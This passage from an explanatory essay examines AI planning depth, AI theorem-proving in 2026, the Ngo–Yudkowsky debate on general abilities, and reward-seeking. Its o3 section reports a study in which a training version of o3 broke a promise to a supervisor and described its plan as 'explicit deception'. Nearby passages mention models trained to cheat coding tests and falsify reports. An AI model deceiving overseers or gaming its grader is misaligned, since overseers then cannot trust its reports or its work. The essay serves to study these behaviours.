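|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 or −6 | −6 |
| B | 3 | 2 or 1 | 1 |

A shallow player compares 5 with 3 and chooses A. A deeper player expects the opponent to choose the reply with the lowest score, so it compares −6 with 1 and chooses B. In a longer tree, the deeper player works backward from the last moves, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's.

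Chen and colleagues also allowed for players in between, who give the later positions a weight γ between 0 and 1:

value of a move = (1 − γ) × score straight after it + γ × score after the opponent's best reply.

Here A is worth 5 − 11γ and B is worth 3 − 2γ, so the player switches to B once γ exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22.

Researchers can estimate γ from a player's choices. In Chen and colleagues' equations, the chance of choosing a move is proportional to e raised to the move's value. A shallow player would therefore choose A 88% of the time, and a fully deep one less than 0.1% of the time. Someone who regularly chooses moves like A is almost certainly ignoring the replies.

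The estimate of γ was close to zero for every language model with enough usable data. When only one of the two extreme versions predicted a move correctly, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times. In contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a program that searches deeply fits people's moves better than one that doesn't.

To test whether written reasoning affects a model's move, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns for the three models. When they put back only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5–4.5% of turns. Putting back the deeper analysis as well lowered these figures by at most 2.1 percentage points. The written reasoning therefore affects the move, but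 the deeper analysis has little effect.

This test has a weakness, because a paragraph that sums up a line of play may mention only its first move. A sentence like "So this move is strong" could then survive the deletion and preserve the result of a deep analysis even though the analysis itself was deleted. The estimates of γ don't have this problem, but they depend on the scoring formula, which already counts the opponent's unblocked lines. A shallow player can therefore see an immediate threat without considering any replies.

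The results for models and people are also hard to compare, because Chen and colleagues read the models' search depth from text, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's depth from their moves, and those people had practised. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people playing board games that were new to them. A program that looks one move ahead predicted their choices better than one that looks about five moves ahead, and it was the best fit in 37 of the 41 games. The language models may therefore resemble human beginners, but people search more deeply as they improve, while the stronger models mostly considered more first moves. Beginners also have no obvious reason to work out long lines of play and then ignore them.

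The largest gap in the evidence is that Chen and colleagues could not analyse 13 models, including GPT-5, OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. The analysis also leaves out models released since the study, so the best current systems may not be equally short-sighted.

### Planning inside the network

A language model might also plan without writing anything down. It produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass, and could in principle look ahead during that run.

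In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models can plan. They gave models a map in which several paths of equal length lead from a centre, and asked for the first stop on the path to a given end point. Suppose the links are 5–8, 8–2 and 2–9 on one path, and 5–3, 3–7 and 7–4 on the other. To get from 5 to 4, a solver has to trace back from 4 to 7 to 3, so the answer is 3. All the first stops look alike, so a model that can't trace the path can only guess.

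A tiny network trained only on this task learned to handle paths of three steps. After extra training on the task, GPT-4o handled five. The much newer GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, did better than guessing on paths of up to five steps, or up to seven if the prompt included examples. Models that could write out the intermediate steps quickly learned to solve paths of twenty steps.

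Different training can raise this limit in such networks. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed short problems with long ones. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) reports that training a model to look several steps ahead internally improved its performance on puzzles such as Sudoku. But ordinary training seems to produce only short plans inside the network. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) calls it unlikely that a model has worked out its whole line of reasoning before it starts writing.

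Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for individual plans inside models from the Qwen-3 family. They gave the models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". In the largest model they analysed in detail, they found internal features that stood for "accountant" before the model had written the article. When they switched these features off, the model became less likely to write "an". When they amplified such features in cases where a model had got the article wrong, it became more likely to get it right.

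The planning was much weaker over longer distances. When completing a rhyming couplet, the larger models often represented a rhyme sound at the end of the first line, and changing the internal features for that sound could change the couplet's final word. But they seldom wrote the second line to lead up to the rhyme. An earlier study had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did this, setting up the rhyme "rabbit" with a line about hunger.

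Hanna and Ameisen insist on such interventions because information about the future isn't necessarily a plan. Anyone who sees a model write 0, 2, 4 can predict that 6 comes next, but the model may only be adding two each time. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes internal states that are compatible with a plan from states that cause the output.

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two small models write lists of random human heights, and tried to predict later numbers from the models' internal states. The predictions improved as the lists grew, which Yan and colleagues interpret as stronger planning. But the models always chose their most probable next token, so the lists may have become more regular and so easier to predict. Without an intervention, the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

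### What a difference in method changes

DeepSeek-R1 is the best case of planning ability without human methods, because versions of it took part in three of these studies. It solved 157 of the 360 contest tasks, got lost in long corridors, and chose four-in-a-row moves as if it had ignored its own lookahead. This combination of abilities would be very strange in a person. Classical planners are a second case, since Scorpion Maidu works in all eight domains and finds plans through a much larger search than any person could carry out.

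The strategies in Gemini's reasoning suggest how a system can solve long tasks without comparing many possible futures. In the block tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This makes some plans longer than necessary, but it always works, and it avoids finishing one part of the goal only to undo it for another. A planner that has found such a procedure needs to keep track of the blocks but hardly needs to search. People use shortcuts like this too, so the difference between people and models may be smaller in these tasks than in four-in-a-row.

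A difference in method doesn't matter to the definition claim if the standard is human-like results. But the contest tests only part of what the definition requires, because each task stays within one domain and lists every relevant object and action. In the plan to buy milk, by contrast, nobody tells the planner that hiring a car requires a licence. The contest therefore shows that one system can plan in many domains, but not whether it can make a single plan that spans several.

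The possibility claim becomes stronger, because these results show that several different methods can produce good plans, at least for tasks with fixed rules.

Developers have more ways to reach general planning, so they are more likely to succeed, but human planning becomes a worse guide to what the resulting systems can do. A person who can schedule lifts over 1,729 steps can be expected to push a box down a corridor, but this expectation has been unreliable for language models. Hanna and Ameisen also found that the Qwen-3 models had learned separate mechanisms for different planning tasks. That counts against shared subproblems, but the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Gemini's success in domains it didn't recognise suggests that larger models have learned something more general.

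Requiring the shortest possible plan would be a good way to distinguish deep planning from efficient procedures. Putting every block on the table would then often fail, because the planner would have to compare alternatives and show that none is shorter. Corrêa and colleagues didn't test this, but they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plans.

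## Machines that prove theorems: whether abilities arrive together

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky argued on Discord about whether a machine could become superhuman at mathematics and little else. Ngo imagined training one system to set theorems and another to prove them. He expected the prover to become far better than any person without having goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much proofs have in common with other things people do, because humans prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other humans. He said that anyone who knew what mathematicians reuse from those older tasks would find it more plausible that a theorem-prover could learn to make tools and manipulate people.

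The forecast claim depends partly on whether Yudkowsky or Ngo was right. Developers who want only an AI mathematician may get something close to a general planner if Yudkowsky was right, but if Ngo was, they can build the mathematician without general planning ability.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky compared the problem to driving. A system trained only on red cars could drive blue ones with a few alterations, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Its developer might train it to refuse blue cars, but can't easily make it very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones. Even if the system has never driven a blue car, a small change in what it is working on could bring out the ability.

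The comparison makes the claim clear but doesn't support it. Paint is obviously irrelevant to driving, but nobody knows whether the differences between making handaxes and doing algebra matter as little. Even on Arbital's account, most pairs of real tasks are much less alike than driving a red car and driving a blue one.

Yudkowsky did point out that mathematicians, like planners, set themselves smaller goals on the way to larger ones. Someone who wants to show that √2 is not a fraction p/q in lowest terms can try to show that p and q would both have to be even. For that they need to know that p is even whenever p² is, so they prove this first. Someone who wants a carton of milk and works out that they must first hire a car is chaining backward in the same way. But GPS also chained backward, on eleven kinds of task, and it never learned another kind by itself. So even if two abilities both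 use backward chaining, having one does not guarantee having the other.

Yudkowsky also repeated Arbital's argument that people underestimate how much tasks have in common because they don't know how abilities work. Ngo answered that the same ignorance can make people lump separate abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of the visual and auditory cortex might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. The details of how abilities work would settle the matter, but Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining them.

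The handaxe argument has another weakness. Our ancestors did not survive by proving theorems, so human mathematicians had to reuse abilities that evolved for something else. This shows that abilities used in toolmaking can lead to mathematics. A machine that starts with mathematics might learn to prove theorems in a different way, without gaining any ability useful for making tools.

### A prover made of shallow patterns

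Yudkowsky conceded that a machine might prove a hard theorem, such as the ABC conjecture about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum, without thinking deeply. A system could memorise a huge number of fairly shallow patterns by practising against itself, then use them to search a long way. He was not sure that this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out. He thought the system would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search, and that such a system might be much easier to build than a mathematician that was also an agent.

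He did not extend the concession to science. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and usually has to design experiments to test them. Designing an experiment is a kind of planning, because it means finding an arrangement whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Ngo thought a machine could have a little of this ability without having much of it. Yudkowsky thought the machinery needed to have any of it mattered more than the amount. In his example, people in the 16th century would have found it hardly easier to make one mRNA vaccine than to make millions.

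They roughly agreed that shallow learning can be recognised by giving the system a problem slightly outside its training and seeing whether it fails. A system that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 would have learned multiplication shallowly. Yudkowsky admitted that he would have liked to use this as an example of two separate skills, but that Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, had already shown that they were close together.

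Because of the concession, a superhuman theorem-prover would not by itself prove either of them wrong. That would also depend on what else the prover can do and whether it learned those abilities from mathematics.

### How people and networks learn

Ngo gave two reasons why machines might be less general than the human example suggests. One is that evolution trained humans in environments where they had to survive all day, whereas developers can train a machine on mathematics. He thought people's desire for power came largely from this history and resembled the struggle for position within a tribe. Yudkowsky agreed about the history but did not think it was the only source of this desire, and Ngo accepted this.

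His other reason was the "genomic bottleneck". The human genome's roughly three billion letters hold at most 750 megabytes of information, or about one bit for every 17,000 of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Parents also can't write what they have learned into a child's brain. Each person has to learn about the world from the beginning, so evolution had to produce good learners. Ngo argued that people would be much worse at new tasks if the genome had carried more knowledge. By contrast, training adjusts a neural network's connections directly, and every copy of the network starts with the results.

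Yudkowsky accepted this too, and later in the conversation he called the bottleneck a valid reason why humans generalise. But language models have a bottleneck too, because developers train them on far more text than they could store word for word. A model therefore does better if it finds regularities that hold across many subjects. Ngo's argument shows that the pressure on networks differs from the pressure on brains, but not as clearly that it is weaker.

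Ngo expected machines to lack any trait that their training did not reward. He described an agent that runs scientific experiments very well for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week, because nobody trained it to remember for longer. He said a chief executive needs to stay coherent over long periods in a way that a mathematician doesn't. Yudkowsky countered with Transformer-XL, a language model that he recalled had been trained on stretches of about 380 tokens and then worked on stretches of about 4,000. The tenfold increase did not surprise Ngo, but a hundredfold one would have surprised him a little.

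### The proofs of 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, which is close to the machine in Yudkowsky's concession. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's search method and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, writing their proofs in ordinary prose. The large results of 2026 also came from this broader kind of system.

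The clearest case came in July, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The conjecture concerned when a set of polynomial equations can be run in reverse. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to Alpöge. Fable 5 was a general-purpose model that Anthropic had already released, and it also wrote software and answered everyday questions.

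OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed in October. Suppose each town on a map must have one of a fixed number of colours, and each road has a rule under which the colour of the town at either end determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, it is easy to find the colours by trying each colour for one town and following the roads. The conjecture concerns maps where a few rules must be broken. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) explains that even a poor approximation can then be extremely hard to find. More exactly, with enough colours it is NP-hard to tell maps where nearly all the rules can hold from maps where almost none can.

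The proof was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on the same day. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an "internal frontier model" that the company intends to release, and says that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The same model produced the proof in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. A system that works on fluids and on colouring problems is broad within mathematics, and "frontier model" usually means a company's most capable general-purpose system. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports OpenAI as saying that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The hardest ones could still have required more human direction.

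People did much more to direct the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. Alpöge had the idea of combining two lines of thought that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". For example, Claude suggested repeating a central construction √X times for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand times for a sum up to a million.

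The proof came to 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) suggests that this is more Lean than humans had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. It is strong evidence of what Claude can do with an expert who knows where to look, but weaker evidence that Claude would have found the starting point alone.

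Claude needed less help with VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 about which formulas can be computed with few arithmetic steps. A 2-by-2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d has the determinant ad − bc and the permanent ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of more than two quintillion products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand arithmetic steps. The theorem implies that the permanent of a table of ordinary numbers has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications required grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

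Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal research version of Claude found the proof and wrote the 70-page paper and 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's staff helped with the presentation. OpenAI published its own proof about four hours later. Zhang (2026) reports in *Two AI Companies Publish Proofs of “VP≠VNP” on the Same Day* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. Internal versions may have had extra training in mathematics, so they are less certain examples of general-purpose models than Fable 5.

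None of this fits the machine in Yudkowsky's concession very well. Three hours of thinking is a lot for one problem but very little compared with the 21 million games of Go that AlphaZero played. The proofs also contain new ideas. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) includes messages from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, telling her husband that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those that earlier researchers had used. Novelty rules out simple copying but not shallow patterns, since AlphaZero taught itself strong chess without human games.

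Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she had to ask another model to gather its main claims from different pages. A person who could find such a proof could almost certainly explain it better. In 2021 Yudkowsky was careful to describe a machine that proves theorems without having to explain them to humans, and this paper is a good reason to treat proving and explaining as separate abilities.

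### What a single scale can measure

If abilities arrive together, a model that is better at one test should usually be better at the others. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, comes close to assuming this. It gives each model one number for capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))).

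Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all its scores. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one with 164 should score 80%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and the same slope, the same models should score 12% and 35%. Epoch estimates that the best models gained about 14 points a year from September 2024. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

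A good fit to a single scale suggests that abilities rise together, but it doesn't explain why. Suppose three companies have budgets of one, two and three million dollars, and each spends half on teaching its model French and half on teaching it chess. The models' scores in the two skills would correlate almost perfectly even if learning French never improved a model's chess. Real AI companies similarly work on many skills at once, and later models have had more data and computing power for all of them.

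The same problem affects studies that look for a *g* factor in machines. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) found one among 591 language models that had taken 12 tests, and asked in their title whether it indicated general intelligence or only achievement. Krakauer's common factor was weaker among the newer models, of which there were only four. Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for patterns beyond the common one and found that some models, especially Claude models, did better than expected at acting as agents and worse at mathematics and vision. So mathematical and agentic skills, which Yudkowsky expected to be close, were among those that diverged most visibly in the models of 2025.

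Training a model on one subject and testing it on others can separate shared skill from shared spending. For *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, also improved in other domains, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general abilities. The researchers also tested more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not transferred those gains to other domains.

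This result is better evidence for shared subproblems than any correlation, and it suggests that the method of training matters as much as the subject. It also fits GPT-5's success in the planning contest, which Corrêa and colleagues attribute mainly to training in reasoning. But the model in the experiment had already read a vast amount of text on many subjects. Training on mathematics may have taught it to make better use of what it already knew about other subjects, rather than taught it anything new about them.

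### Tasks that nobody can check

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Training may explain the gap, because Lean can accept or reject a proof automatically, which lets a model practise on millions of theorems. A company's five-year plan gives one result after five years, and even then nobody can be sure whether the plan or the economy was responsible.

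Yudkowsky set nearly the same limit in his reaction to the Riemann proof. According to Mowshowitz, he expected the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test", and stressed that this includes making AI better at making AI. Williams considers the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

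A wedding is a fair example of cross-domain planning. It involves caterers, weather, money and relatives, and it happens once. But part of the gap between proving theorems and planning weddings may come from measurement. Researchers can count proved theorems but need human judges to compare wedding plans, so progress on open-ended tasks is easier to miss. The gap is also compatible with shared abilities, since a model could have most of what it takes to plan a wedding and lack only the practice to do it reliably, like Yudkowsky's driver who has driven red cars but never a blue one.

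### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed a different way for machines to become competent at everything. He described "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job, such as translating documents or designing circuits, with limited time and resources. Services can increasingly develop new services, so the collection can come to cover any task people want done. The collection would then be general, although no single service has to pursue a long-term goal of its own.

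For the milk plan, one service would find the nearest supermarket, another would compare car-hire prices and a third would book the car. The person who wants the milk would choose between the options. The plan covers several domains, but they are connected mostly by how the services are arranged and by the person's own reasoning.

Much of the mathematics of 2026 was done this way. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, and a different model, GPT‑6 Astra, translated it into Lean in 17 more, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. People chose the problem, and the job ended with the proof. One broad model handled every branch of mathematics, so the collection did not need a separate specialist for each. Drexler's proposal allows for this because he limits the goals each system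 is given, not its knowledge.

Drexler's proposal is weaker when the hard part is connecting the jobs. A booking service won't check whether the driver has a licence unless somebody thought to include that check. If a person has to foresee every such connection, that person is still the general planner, and the system can't plan across domains better than they can. Customers who want better plans then have a reason to let a machine do the organising too. That machine would be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to do without, unless it also worked on bounded jobs and returned to people for each new one.

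### Who was right in 2021

Ngo was right that machines could become extraordinarily good at proofs without becoming equally good at everything else. Language models lost count in corridors, wrote a historic proof that an expert could hardly read, and still do better on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as made of shallow patterns, and one would expect such a machine to have uneven abilities. But he was not sure that shallow patterns could prove even one theorem slightly beyond human reach, and the models of 2026 proved many such theorems.

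Yudkowsky came closer than Ngo to predicting what kind of machine would prove theorems. Ngo had pictured a mind that understood mathematics better than people do but might understand nothing else, or only a few other sciences. The models that proved these theorems could also write programs and hold conversations, and the narrower AlphaProof lost its lead within a year. Yudkowsky also suspected that enlarging GPT-3 would not be enough, partly because nobody could make it search more deeply the way they could with MuZero. Developers have since added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, which gives them similar control over their models. Overall, Yudkowsky predicted better than Hanson, who had expected machines to need separate content for each domain.

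Ngo's worry about coherence has held up less well. The Navier–Stokes agents worked towards one result for more than three and a half days. But there were many of them, and any one may have worked for a much shorter time, so this doesn't show that a single system could run a company for a year.

The proofs can't settle whether mathematical ability brings other abilities with it, because developers had already trained these models on writing about nearly every subject. They also don't show whether the models have goals in the world. Williams recalls a scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved the hypothesis without doing this, as Ngo would have expected, but a system that couldn't convert the solar system would have left it alone whatever its goals were.

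A cleaner test would be to train a network on formal mathematics alone, with no human writing, until it could prove theorems of this difficulty. Researchers could then measure whether it learned tool design or negotiation with people faster than an untrained network of the same size. Companies have little reason to pay for this, since human writing is cheap and makes the network better at mathematics.

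## OpenAI's o3 in training: whether general planners prefer final outcomes

The forecast claim is that sufficiently capable AI systems will plan across domains and also have preferences over outcomes. We can't infer these preferences from good planning, since a machine like Ngo's theorem-prover could plan very well without goals in the outside world. We also can't infer them from good behaviour, because a model that aims to help its users and a model that aims only at a high score will act alike as long as helping earns a high score.

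*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these two aims in o3, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason through problems. Most of the researchers work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and the rest work at OpenAI.

### What o3 did when its grader and its users disagreed

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 released to the public.

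A model that reads about the grader's wishes in its instructions may suspect that it is being tested. The researchers therefore wrote thousands of false documents, including news articles, memos and blog posts, and trained copies of each version on them. In one set, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and the users preferred double ones, a choice that doesn't affect how the code runs. The researchers trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. No document showed an AI following either preference, so the copies had no examples to imitate.

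The disagreement is essential to the method. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, a helpful model might have inferred that users like single quotation marks too. The measure compares the two copies:

grader gap = (how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the rival doesn't) − (how often it uses that style when the rival prefers it and the grader doesn't).

The researchers tried three rivals: users, OpenAI's leaders, and an invented European law that served as a control. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the earliest version to the latest against every rival. The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of the rivals against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

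In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the percentage of attempts in which each copy broke its promise.

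| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Training had made its honesty depend on the grader. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders condemn broken promises and worked out that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out.

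### What kind of preference this is

Habit explains these results less easily than it explains the tampering with chess files, because the documents changed the model's beliefs without rewarding any new behaviour. Lind's simulated raven would have kept choosing the stone until new rewards changed the stone's value. The late version changed its behaviour as soon as it had different information, as a planner would. It could still have been following the rule "do what graders like" without comparing outcomes, much as an employee can follow a dress code without imagining the manager's reaction.

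The late version kept its promises mainly when it expected the grader to reward that, so promise-keeping looks like an instrumental preference. It vanished when the grader stopped rewarding it, just as a traveller stops wanting to be at the airport when the airline cancels the flight. The model might have wanted a high grade for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to some other goal. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition doesn't distinguish these cases. So the study found a preference that organises other preferences, but didn't establish that it is final.

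It also doesn't show a preference about the distant future. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, points out in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that a reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, and that several copies running at once generally don't share a goal. A grade for a short coding task is an outcome, but it arrives within minutes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" for something even narrower, such as a tendency to close every bracket in a program. In that sense, a system can have many motivations and no long-term goal.

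The evidence on stability is mixed. The preference for the grader's approval persisted against several competing preferences, on matters ranging from quotation marks to honesty, including in a second test where the model could falsify reports. But it also grew during training, so the developers' methods changed it. The main evidence comes from one run and mostly from short programming tasks, so results from other runs could differ.

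Two models that Redwood had trained to cheat on coding tests provide some independent support. On one style preference, the first, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the second, based on Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so at least the first had apparently learned something broader than those tricks.

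### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A general planner needs practice in many kinds of task, and more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely to emerge. This hypothesis came from a toy model described in *Physics of RL*. Apollo Research's later *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning.

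An invented example shows why. Suppose two strategies each earn a model slightly more reward than honest work. One is a trick that works in only one kind of task. The other is reward-seeking, or reasoning about what the grader wants, which works in every task. Honest work starts with a weight of 1, the trick with 0.1 and reward-seeking with 0.0001. Each training round in which a strategy helps multiplies its weight by 1.01, and the developer can run at most 1,000 rounds.

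| Strategy | Weight at the start | After 1,000 rounds on one kind of task | After 100 rounds on each of ten kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick for one kind of task | 0.1 | 2,100 | 0.27 |
| Reward-seeking | 0.0001 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The trick stays a thousand times as common as reward-seeking when training has one kind of task. When there are ten kinds, each trick is practiced only a tenth as much, and reward-seeking becomes more common than any of them. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can similarly make reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at first.

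Real training is less simple. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about another language model, gives the growth in a behaviour's weight per batch of training as

growth = learning constant × share of attempts that show the behaviour × average advantage of those attempts.

A rare behaviour also grows more slowly because it appears in fewer attempts, so reward-seeking would need more time or more variety to catch up than the table shows. The report's developers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning predicted its spread better when combined with its advantage under the reward.

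Variety also favours every other general strategy, including a sincere effort to do what the user asked. Reward-seeking beats that effort only where the grader makes mistakes, for instance by accepting code that passes its tests but doesn't work. In the example, the 1% advantage in each round stands for those mistakes. With a perfect grader, reward-seeking would have no advantage, but it also wouldn't lower the model's reward, so training couldn't remove it.

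### What evolution gave people to want

The argument is modelled on humans, so it matters whether they have the kind of preferences the forecast claim describes. Natural selection favoured one result, the spread of genes, but people pursue many others. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky points out that nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the 20th century. An ancestor who wanted only to spread genes would have had to work out that eating, making friends and caring for children all served that purpose, and nobody knew enough to do so. Selection instead gave people, as it gave squirrels, a liking for things that tended to go with reproduction in ancestral conditions, such as sweet food, sex, status and the company of their children.

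People want these things for their own sake. Someone who learns that a pudding will not give them more grandchildren still enjoys it, and few men regularly donate sperm, even though doing so could give them more children. Humans therefore have many final preferences, but none of them is for the result that natural selection shaped humans to produce.

The late version of o3 seems to have come closer than humans to aiming at what it was selected for. This may be because language models are trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning, whereas our ancestors knew nothing about genes. The human case thus supports the idea that strong selection can produce a planner with final preferences, but it is a poor guide to what a machine's preferences would be.

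### Two bets and a money pump

People's preferences aren't always consistent either. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of bets, and two years later they repeated them with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One of the casino's pairs was:

- the safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- the long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

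The safe bet and the long shot are each worth 9 chips on average. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, apparently because the size of the prize influences them more when they set prices than when they choose. In the first 1971 experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it with real money.

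Such a person can lose chips without any bad luck. Suppose they would trade the long shot for 11 chips, or 11 chips for the long shot, and would do the same with the safe bet at 8 chips, but prefer the safe bet when choosing between the two.

1. A dealer sells them the long shot for 11 chips.
2. The dealer offers to swap it for the safe bet, and they accept.
3. The dealer buys the safe bet back for 8 chips.

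They agreed to every trade and now have no bet and 3 fewer chips. The dealer can repeat this as long as their preferences stay the same. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

Some argue from money pumps that capable machines will have consistent preferences over outcomes. A machine that loses resources in this way gets less of whatever it wants, so developers, competition or the machine itself will tend to remove the inconsistency. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses as if it were maximising the average value of a utility function if its preferences meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete, meaning that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The other two are technical conditions about gambles. Yudkowsky and others have argued that sufficiently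 capable agents will therefore look like maximisers of expected utility.

People become more consistent when inconsistency costs them money. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) put participants through trades like the dealer's, and the reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds. But the participants learned about bets because somebody was exploiting their choices. Few people meet anyone who exploits inconsistencies between, say, their views on holidays and their views on friendship.

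### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that any behaviour can count as maximising a utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the universe in which it makes exactly those twitches, and 0 to every other history. But nobody would say that the robot is pursuing a goal.

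The same device can justify the gambler's trades. If the gambler assigns the highest value to a history in which they buy the long shot, swap it and end up 3 chips poorer, they have lost nothing they value. Accepting the dealer's trades is a mistake only if the gambler cares about chips.

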